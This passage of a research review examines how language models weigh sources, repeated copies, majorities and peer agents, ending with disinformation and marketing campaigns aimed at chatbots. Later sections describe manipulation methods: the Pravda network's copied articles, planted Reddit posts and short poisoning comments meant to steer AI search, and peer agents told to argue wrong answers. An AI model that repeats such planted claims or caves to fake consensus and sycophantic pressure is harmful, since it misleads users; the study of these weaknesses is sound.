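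Mammen and colleagues also found that a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer made this model more confident, which is a problem for any system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a human.

A source label has limited effect when the claim is absurd. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked two models to price a product and attributed a suggested price to an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally gave more weight to more credible sources. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered mainly when the suggestion matched the price the model would have recommended anyway. In their first recommendations, both models largely rejected prices that made no economic sense, regardless of the source. Claude gave way much more often when the user repeated the suggestion afterwards.

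### Whether reasoning helps

The audit and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* both required a one-word or one-letter answer, and the audit switched extended reasoning off. Mammen and colleagues included models trained to reason, but read their answers directly from the output probabilities, so these models could not reason first either. People often use models that reason before answering, and those may behave differently.

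In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), step-by-step reasoning cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also mostly removed models' tendency to conform more to a majority from their own group, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models are less swayed by other people's opinions when they can work out the answer themselves. In the experiment, a user pushed a wrong answer for three turns, sometimes adding an appeal to authority or popularity. With reasoning off, eight models accepted the wrong answer 35.5% of the time on hard logic puzzles that they couldn't solve, but only 3.5% of the time on those that they could. When two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning, their rates on these puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

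Appeals to authority and other fallacies added nothing to the effect of plain repetition in this experiment. This seems to contradict the audit, but the user in every conversation was already insisting on the wrong answer, which left less for an appeal to authority to add. The models could also write full replies, so they could partly work through the problem even with reasoning off.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from following an authority's wrong hint, and that the model often writes a fluent justification for the hinted answer. Its main example comes from Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes models that reason correctly, note that an authority disagrees, start to question their own reasoning, and then adopt the authority's answer.

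Reasoning probably helps most when the model can check the answer itself, as with a logic puzzle. A model can't work out how long a bicycle light runs by reasoning alone. If it has to choose between an engineer's opinion and a bench test, it can only reason about which is better evidence, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Source names in live search

Nearly all search results show a source, though most have no "expert" label. *Source Preference in the Wild* tests how much the source affects which results agents choose when they search the live web. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and scholarly papers. Each search returned up to ten results with a title, a short excerpt and a web address, and the agents chose from these without opening the pages.

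Results from different sites differ in quality, so the researchers compared items that a separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged to meet the same requirements of the request. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. They then calculated how much more or less often each agent chose items from a given source than from an average one.

All 12 models preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were mostly similar. They all preferred Walmart and arXiv, and avoided Facebook when looking for a place to stay. Avoiding Facebook is reasonable, since a Facebook page is often a poor place to book a room. It's less obvious why ten models preferred Booking.com while half of them avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

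The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other did, plus one more. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source, agents that chose exactly one of the two chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, they did so 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, the figure was 19%. (All three are medians across models and types of request.)

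Some of these apparent override errors may not be errors, because the model that counted the requirements read only the title and excerpt, and an item can meet a requirement that its excerpt doesn't mention. The 68% also doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because items from preferred sources may have been better in ways that the requirements didn't capture.

Two further tests isolate the effect of the source's name. In the first, the researchers hid the web addresses and source names in the same lists of results, then restored them. This raised the scores of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 percentage points and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9. Most of the change came from the web address alone. For comparison, among the most common sources, the median score was +15 for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. These figures cover different sets of sources,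 but they suggest that much of the preference comes from the items themselves, or from clues to the source that remain in the text.

In the second test, the researchers swapped the web addresses of two items that met the same requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 63% of the time when the product carried the preferred source's address and 37% of the time when it carried the other source's address. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 82% and 18%. The effects were generally smaller for places to stay and scholarly papers, and for two models the effect on places to stay was close to zero.

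### How a name becomes a shortcut

Models may have learned these preferences because they are often useful. Among the 20 most common sources for each model, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for scholarly papers. A source's name is therefore evidence about an item when the agent knows little else, but continuing to rely on the name after seeing the item's details is a problem.

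The researchers showed that training can produce this habit. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely. The better product always met more requirements, but in one version of the training data it also carried Kelto's name 80% of the time.

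After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements. Averaged over the invented pairs, they picked the favoured shop 70% to 75% of the time. When that shop had supplied only 20% of the better products in training, they picked it 25% to 29% of the time. When it had supplied half, they showed almost no preference. Training could also weaken an existing preference. The models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time, and balanced training data brought this close to 50%.

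This shows that such training can create a preference for a source, but not that it created the preferences seen in commercial models. Khan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models favour news outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. The number of times each outlet's name appeared near the phrase didn't match the models' rankings. Two models built from the same base model but trained differently afterwards also had markedly different preferences, which fits the idea that later training matters.

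### The right journal for the subject

A preference for a source can also reflect knowledge about it. Khan and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source names, and some of the models' choices were sensible. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health and medicine, but only 19% of the time on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

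A careful human might do the same, since a medical journal's referees are less likely to catch errors in a paper on computer vision. But the models' information about sources was incomplete. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but 53% when it was identified by its X handle.

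Names also influenced choices between real news stories. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the left, centre and right, and asked models to choose one of three articles about each event. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left and centre outlets, even when those names appeared on articles from the right. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

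### Why telling a model to ignore the source mostly fails

Telling the model not to favour any source did little when Khan and colleagues tried it with the news articles, and in some cases the preference grew stronger.

*Source Preference in the Wild* found that agents often used the source to fill in missing facts, which may help explain the preference. One agent had to find a Star Wars shirt for under $50. Neither excerpt gave a price, so it chose the Walmart listing, citing "typical Walmart pricing". The researchers tried three remedies on pairs of products like these. They added the same acceptable price to both products, told the agent that the source had no relation to the price, or told it that the less preferred retailer was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred source.

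| Model | No remedy | Same price added | Told source and price are unrelated | Told the other retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Stating the actual price lowered GPT-5.4 nano's and Qwen3.5's preference for the source by only three or four points, so they must have favoured it mostly for other reasons. Telling them to drop their assumptions about price was therefore unlikely to have much effect. Tulu is a better test of that instruction because stating the price lowered its preference by 28 points, which suggests that assumptions about price mattered a great deal. Yet telling it to drop those assumptions had no effect.

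A likely explanation, though nobody has tested it directly, is that the instruction takes away one reason for choosing without supplying another. The agent still has to pick a product, and the source is still the most informative difference between the two. Telling the agent that the other retailer is cheap gives it another reason to choose. Khan and colleagues saw a similar contrast when models chose between sellers on Amazon. When asked to focus on price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%.

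A model can also learn to sound independent without being independent. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* describes models that learned from examples of unbiased reasoning. These models wrote that they should not let popular opinion influence them, but they did not analyze the question and gave the wrong answer.

Telling an agent that a particular retailer is cheap works better, but it replaces one assumption with another, which may be false. It also requires someone to know in advance which sources the agent avoids. Hiding the names is simpler, and it weakened the preference in all 11 models tested this way. But without names, the agent can't tell a medical journal from a supplement shop when their excerpts look alike, so a system might do better to keep the names and show each source's measured accuracy record.

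## How repetition and agreement outweigh better sources

A model gives less weight to a trusted source's name when the text it reads repeats the opposing claim. Suppose a model finds three reports that the Birch light outlasts the Alder light. The reports agree independently if three hobbyists each timed both lights. But one hobbyist may have timed them and two other sites copied the result, or the search tool may have returned the same page three times.

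If each bench test has a likelihood ratio of 19, three independent tests have a combined ratio of 6,859, but one test and two copies of it still have a ratio of 19. A system that only counts reports will treat both cases alike.

### Two copies against a government record

Schuster and colleagues also used their 13 open-weight models and invented facts to test how repetition affects the choice between conflicting sources. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables and showed the models each pair in both orders. As in their test of audience size, they measured preference by the change in an answer's probability:

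preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose two tables give different dates of birth for the same person, and a model gives one date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 62% when a government agency supplies the table with that date and a social media user supplies the other, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

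Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The researchers then set one government table against social media accounts that supplied the other answer. They varied how many accounts they named and how many times the accounts' table appeared. The figures are changes in the average preference from its value with one account and one table.

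| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One account named | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named | 6.2 points | 33.9 points |

Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second endorser. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured the social media answer, whether one account or two had supplied it. When the table appeared once, supplied by two accounts, the models still favoured the government's answer.

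Two independent accounts that agree can rightly outweigh a more reliable agency. If each account is right 80% of the time and the agency 90%, the accounts' combined likelihood ratio is 16, compared with the agency's 9. But showing one account's table twice adds no evidence, so its ratio stays at 4 and the agency's answer should be preferred. The models instead counted the repeat as new evidence, which is a mistake whichever answer is right.

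The models also tended to favour a repeated table with no source over a single table with a named source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source did reduce its influence somewhat.

### Teaching a model to discount repeats

Schuster and colleagues first tried prompting the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, especially when the same account appeared twice, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

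They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. A frozen copy of the model, the "teacher", read each pair of tables once. A second copy, the "student", learned to give the same probabilities as the teacher even when one of the tables appeared twice. The training minimised

0.2 × (difference from teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from teacher with repetition)

where each difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's existing source preferences, and the second makes it ignore the repeat.

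The training used newspapers and named people, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts, so the student model could not succeed by memorising which kinds of source to trust. Combining the fine-tuning with a prompt to consider credibility gave the best results. When a government table competed with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of the original preference.

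In comparisons between the government and social media accounts, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 after training, while the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. Repetition could easily overturn the weak preference before training, but afterwards the preference was larger than the average effect of a repeat.

This remedy might also teach the student model to discount real agreement. Two registries that independently record the same person's date of birth will produce the same entry, and the training gives the model no way to tell such matches from copies. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would have worked in their simple setting, but that deleting them without regard to source would be inappropriate in a realistic one.

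The tests were also artificial in that the models read tables instead of articles, had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Both answers were equally plausible, whereas a real claim may be absurd. In a separate test of the source ranking, the models could say that the question had no answer, but most still usually chose one of the two answers. When the sources were named, Qwen2.5 32B gave the no-answer option an average probability of 46%, and OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2%. Schuster and colleagues didn't report whether offering this option would weaken the effect of repetition.

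### Reprints and rewrites in the news

Copies are common in real news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows what share of 80 false claims each model accepted. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of them.

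| Reports that the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that all reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
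| Three wordings, with a note that all rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, which was appropriate because they had no way to tell them apart. The acceptance rates therefore don't measure gullibility. Comparing one report with three copies of it is more informative, because the copies add no evidence. Llama and phi4 accepted far more claims when they saw three copies from different outlets than when they saw one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

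The effect persisted when Metales and colleagues let the models answer "Unsure" instead of forcing a yes or no. The share of false claims that phi4 rated true rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 11% to 59%, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording is some evidence that reporters worked separately, but a language model can also produce it by rewriting one article in seconds.

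More copies did not always raise acceptance. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three. Some of phi4's decline comes from answers that hit the length limit before giving a verdict, which the researchers counted as not accepting the claim.

Llama 3.2 3B seems to have behaved differently in the two papers. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, it favoured an account whose table appeared twice, but in Metales and colleagues' experiment, three copies from one outlet persuaded it no more often than a single report. The tasks may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities in a choice between two answers, where a small effect can determine which answer the model favours. Metales and colleagues recorded only whether the model accepted an unopposed claim, so a shift in its probabilities would not show up unless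 it changed the answer.

### When repeats persuade and when they don't

Rewrites of one document can also be more persuasive than several separate documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web passages on controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. For a random subset of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that opposed its initial answer, either distinct passages or paraphrases of a single one.

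Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of the questions when given distinct passages and 69.8% when given paraphrases. The Gemini 2.5 model did so on 63.7% and 75.6%, respectively. Distinct passages worked better when there were only one or two, but with more passages, paraphrases worked better. In a related test, asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed their probabilities.

A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct passages came from the open web and most had weak support, so the paraphrases may have had more influence partly because they were written more clearly. Repetition also had less effect when the models started with one passage on each side. In that setting, additional distinct passages influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, although paraphrases sometimes still influenced smaller models more.

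Repetition has little effect on accuracy when the sources agree. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) gave four small models documents about invented events and asked 1,900 questions. Every document supported the correct answer. Showing the same document five times instead of once never raised accuracy and lowered it by at most 3.3 percentage points. Showing five documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points.

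Ross and colleagues attribute this gain to diversity, but a simpler explanation for much of it is that every five-genre set includes an encyclopedia entry, the easiest genre for the models to use. Llama-3.1-8B was right 84.6% of the time with only an encyclopedia entry and 87.8% with all five genres. Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with the entry alone (82.4% against 80.1%). These comparisons are rough because the two figures for each model come from different sets of questions. Still, the extra documents may have helped mainly because one of them was easy to read, and the agreement among them may have contributed little.

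### Counting each source once

Telling a model that reports share a source can make it discount them too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims after one report, but none after three copies with a note that they came from a single source. Treating the copies as one report would have kept acceptance at about 64%. Perhaps the model treated the note as a warning. The overreaction was much smaller when the model could answer "Unsure". It chose that answer for 89% of claims after one report and for every claim with the note.

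"Count each source once" is also the wrong rule when reports share only part of their origin. Suppose a magazine times the lights in three tests with the same charger. A faulty charger would affect all three results, but a slip with the stopwatch would affect only one. The second and third results therefore add some evidence, though less than results from other laboratories would.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested newer models on problems in which a hidden fact was either true or false and two sources each issued three reports about it. Each report was right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly the errors in reports from the same source were correlated, and the prompt gave the numbers needed to calculate the exact probability that the fact was true.

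| Correlation within a source | Weight of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 |

An instruction to count only each source's earliest report therefore gives the exact probability when later reports are pure copies, but discards evidence in the other cases. When the correlation was zero, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 problems. This raised their mean squared error, relative to the exact probability, by 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by 21 percentage points on every problem. Following the instruction perfectly would give an error of 0.044 on these problems, so both models must have been almost exactly right before they received it.

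GPT-6 Luna followed the same instruction closely in only 165 of the 744 problems, yet its answers improved slightly. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the correlation was 0 or 0.3 and better when it was 0.6 or 1. Shao and colleagues conclude that developers should compare a model's accuracy with and without the instruction, since following it perfectly can make the answers worse.

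Opus and Sol could do the arithmetic when they had the numbers. Web pages rarely include information on how strongly their errors correlate, so a search assistant has to estimate this. The experiment didn't test whether these models can do so.

### One agent and five peers

Shared origins are a particular problem when AI agents consult one another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* notes that three agents that share a model family, documents or tools may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. It also finds that models adopt wrong answers more often when those answers already seemed plausible to them, and copies of one model are likely to make mistakes that the other copies find plausible.

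Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured how agents' answers act as social proof for another agent. A representative agent read the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then gave the final answer. All six agents ran on the same model. The researchers instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The table shows the representative's accuracy on science and mathematics questions with ten options.

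| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers consulted | 46.8% | 54.1% | 42.2% | 37.3% |
| 0 of 5 | 53.8% | 58.7% | 42.5% | 38.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 51.0% | 57.7% | 42.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.8% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 41.2% | 36.2% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 29.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

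Honest peers corrected some errors, raising GPT-4o's accuracy by seven percentage points and Claude's by nearly five. When two of the five peers were misleading, both models still did slightly better than they did alone. Accuracy fell sharply once three peers argued for the wrong answer, and when all five did, Gemma scored far below chance.

Whether consulting peers is worthwhile depends on how often they mislead. If GPT-4o's five peers are either all honest or all misleading on a given question, it benefits from consulting them as long as they mislead on fewer than about 21% of questions. If only three of the five ever mislead, the threshold is about 56%. For Gemma, which gained less than one point from honest peers, the threshold is about 5% even when only three of the five ever mislead.

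The agents also disregarded evidence on another set of questions, each of which came with a short passage containing the answer. GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions about gender correctly on its own, 66% with three misleading peers and 39% with five. In one case, the passage said that a man had thrown a bottle at a bartender after the bartender refused to serve him. When asked who started the fight, Qwen2.5 14B answered that nobody could tell and cited "the majority of the responses".

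Reasoning reduced the effect of misleading peers but did not eliminate it. On similar questions about race and ethnicity, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% with honest peers to 52% with five misleading ones. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini, with GPT-4o as the misleading peers, fell from 99% to 72%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The design probably exaggerates how readily agents give in to a majority. The representative's instructions were to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so following the majority was close to following instructions. The misleading peers also all chose the same wrong option. Honest agents that make mistakes would often choose different wrong options, although models share many of their errors. If three of five honest agents agree on one option out of ten, their answer is usually worth following.

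### Better arguments and longer ones

Ko and colleagues also varied how capable the misleading peers were. The representative, Qwen2.5 7B, answered 29.9% of the academic questions correctly when it faced three misleading peers of its own size, 22.6% when the peers were the larger Qwen2.5 14B, and 25.2% when they were GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the representative never learned which models its peers were and could judge them only by what they wrote, so the effect differs from that of an "expert" label. The researchers suggest that the 14B model was more persuasive than GPT-4o because its style was closer to the representative's own.

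The length of an argument mattered mainly on the gender questions whose passages contained the answer. On these, Qwen2.5 14B was right 81.4% of the time when a single misleading peer wrote one sentence and 71.9% when it wrote three paragraphs. The other four peers were honest and wrote one sentence each. With two misleading peers writing one sentence each, accuracy was lower still, at 65.1%. On the academic questions, length made little difference. A longer text can also contain more arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of words alone persuaded the model.

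### When discussion corrects errors and when it spreads them

Ko and colleagues' representative read its peers' answers once, whereas in a debate every agent can revise its answer after reading the others'. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When agents started in a wrong majority, some models were much better than others at correcting it. A debate can therefore do better than a vote only if enough agents leave a wrong majority and few leave a correct one.

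*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models group discussion using two quantities, how accurate a single agent is and how often agents withhold disagreement. If they withhold it rarely enough, discussion can beat a majority vote even when the initial majority is wrong, because the agents who are right can convince the rest. If they withhold it too often, the group settles on the wrong answer.

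The gains from debate between agents are often small. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate gave only a limited improvement over a majority vote on the agents' first answers. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering separately when both used the same method to combine the answers.

Even if debate leaves accuracy unchanged, it can make agreement less informative. Suppose three independent agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 64.8% of the time. All three agree on 28% of questions, and when they do, they are right 77% of the time. Now suppose the agents discuss each question and any dissenting agent always joins the other two. The group is still right 64.8% of the time, but it is unanimous on every question. A system that sees only the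 final answers and treats them as independent will estimate a 77% chance that they are right.

Telling agents to care about accuracy doesn't reliably prevent this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that offered agents a payoff for each correct answer. The prompt did not make them significantly less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often. Some switches may not be conformity, since a model can also change its answer when simply asked to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore compares agents that see their peers' answers with agents that reconsider alone.

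Discussion can also make model judges less consistent. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and then debate the verdict with a critic for three rounds. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the answers' order, lengthened one answer, added a claim that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason first.

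When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles on one benchmark, swapping the order left 82% of its verdicts unchanged before the debate and 72% after the first round. Further rounds did not reverse this drop. Consistency under the "most people" claim fell less, from 75% to 72%. For GPT-4o mini, the same measure fell from 75% to 67%, then recovered to 70% by the third round.

These scores measure how consistent the verdicts were, not whether they were correct. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree, which could make the verdicts vary more even without bias.

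Ma and colleagues found a much smaller loss, typically within 2%, when several models wrote verdicts separately and a "meta-judge" read them, then chose one or wrote its own. Debate did better with a critic modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With that critic, GPT-4o mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79% before the debate to 83% after three rounds. The modified model made little difference as one of several judges whose verdicts went to a meta-judge, because the meta-judge did not favor that model's verdicts over the others.

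## How popularity is faked and what harm follows

Researchers create copied reports and majorities that favor a wrong answer to study how models respond to them. Advertisers and propagandists create them for money or influence, because doing so is easy. An upvote takes one click, and publishing a story on 150 websites costs little more than publishing it on one. Testing a claim takes more work, since someone who wants to know how long a bicycle light runs has to buy the light, charge it and wait for it to run out.

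Suppose 1,000 members of the forum vote honestly on the two lights and 600 choose the right one. A seller needs only 201 fake votes to reverse the result. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). That figure excludes the fake votes Reddit doesn't detect.

Even occasional fraud limits how strong the evidence from a vote count can be. If the maker of the losing light fakes a win one time in ten, a win for the Alder has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A larger margin doesn't raise the ratio, because the maker can buy as many votes as it needs. The rate of fraud would have to fall to one time in twenty for the vote to match the hobbyist's bench test, which has a ratio of 19.

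Anyone can also make up a bench test, since a test report is only text. But another person can expose a false result by timing the same lights, and upvotes can't be checked this way.

### A news network with few readers

The best-known case involves Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) describe an audit by their employer NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

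The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its roughly 150 sites only republish other people's material, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so popularity with readers is unlikely to explain why chatbots repeated its stories.

An independent check produced a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. They ran each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

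| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Some of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard tested 15 false stories that the network had spread, while Alyukov and colleagues included broad claims that are easy to check. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. The audits also covered different chatbots, so neither percentage is a general rate.

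Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 may have drawn on other sites or on what the model had learned in training. When answers cited Pravda without endorsing the claim, about two-thirds warned readers about it in some way. The rest presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

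### Copies or a lack of competition

Alyukov and colleagues think that most of these citations result from data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. If nobody else has written about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot that searches for it will find only the Pravda story. The rival theory is "LLM grooming", in which the network floods the web with copies to shape chatbots' answers. But Pravda didn't turn up in answers about well-covered claims, as it should have if flooding worked in general.

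I find the data void explanation more convincing, though the evidence for it is thin. The 96 answers without a Pravda citation came from only three prompts, and the chatbots mostly gave the same kind of answer when given the same prompt again. The sample is closer to 52 separate observations, one for each pair of chatbot and prompt, than to 416.

The two explanations are also compatible. Lawfare argues that false stories fill data voids through repetition. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies indiscriminately will fill many voids without aiming at them.

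A single page may be enough, without any copies, when nothing contradicts it. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every false claim after seeing one report. Researchers could test whether the copies or the lack of competing pages explains the effect by comparing obscure stories that appear on one site with equally obscure stories that appear on a hundred. If one page can fill a void, removing duplicates won't solve the problem. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users, and the chatbots that rely on their results, when a query falls into a void, and that they work with news organisations to fill the gaps.

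Some evidence suggests that such gaps can close. In November 2025, the Australian university UTS (2025) informally re-tested two of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two prompts can't establish a trend, and the chatbots may have changed as well as the web.

Copies could have a more lasting effect if they enter a model's training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. In November 2024, the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000, still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

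Nobody knows whether models have learned from these articles. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. The model completed an older article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. That article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and appeared in the archive at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. A model can also recite an article without treating it as true. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's material will "almost certainly" skew future answers therefore seems too confident.

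### Advertising that poses as advice

Companies also use this tactic on Reddit. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported complaints from the moderators of a community about biohacking, or experimenting on one's own body. They said sellers of peptides and hormone therapy had secretly filled the community with promotional posts for AI chatbots to pick up.

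Reddit is an attractive target for fake posts. OpenAI and Google both pay for its content, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, and chatbots cite it often because people trust it as a place for candid opinions. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* reports that Reddit was the site Google's AI Overviews cited most between August 2024 and June 2025. The risk varies between products, though, since the two OpenAI models that Goyal and colleagues tested hardly ever cited Reddit.

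We know much less about how often planted posts succeed. Media Marketing's *Reddit's problem is no longer ordinary spam but marketing written for chatbots* quotes the founder of ReachLLM, an agency that helps brands get mentioned by chatbots. Some of the agency's Reddit content appeared in ChatGPT's answers within a day, and Reddit later removed it. The agency has good reason to talk about its successes, and we don't know how many of its posts had no effect.

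If the account is accurate, it suggests that a planted post doesn't always need many votes, since it can hardly collect them in a day. Research covered by 404 Media and quoted in *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words* also found that a very short comment was often enough to manipulate AI search agents. Popularity may still help a post get retrieved, as the audit of Reddit Answers suggests. A lack of other sources could also matter, because a question about an obscure peptide may have few good answers online. None of these reports compares these explanations.

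Paid promotion is also hard to tell from enthusiasm. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh searched 51,129 comments from six knife communities for astroturfing, which is marketing disguised as spontaneous public opinion. The 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the figures were 31% and 8%.

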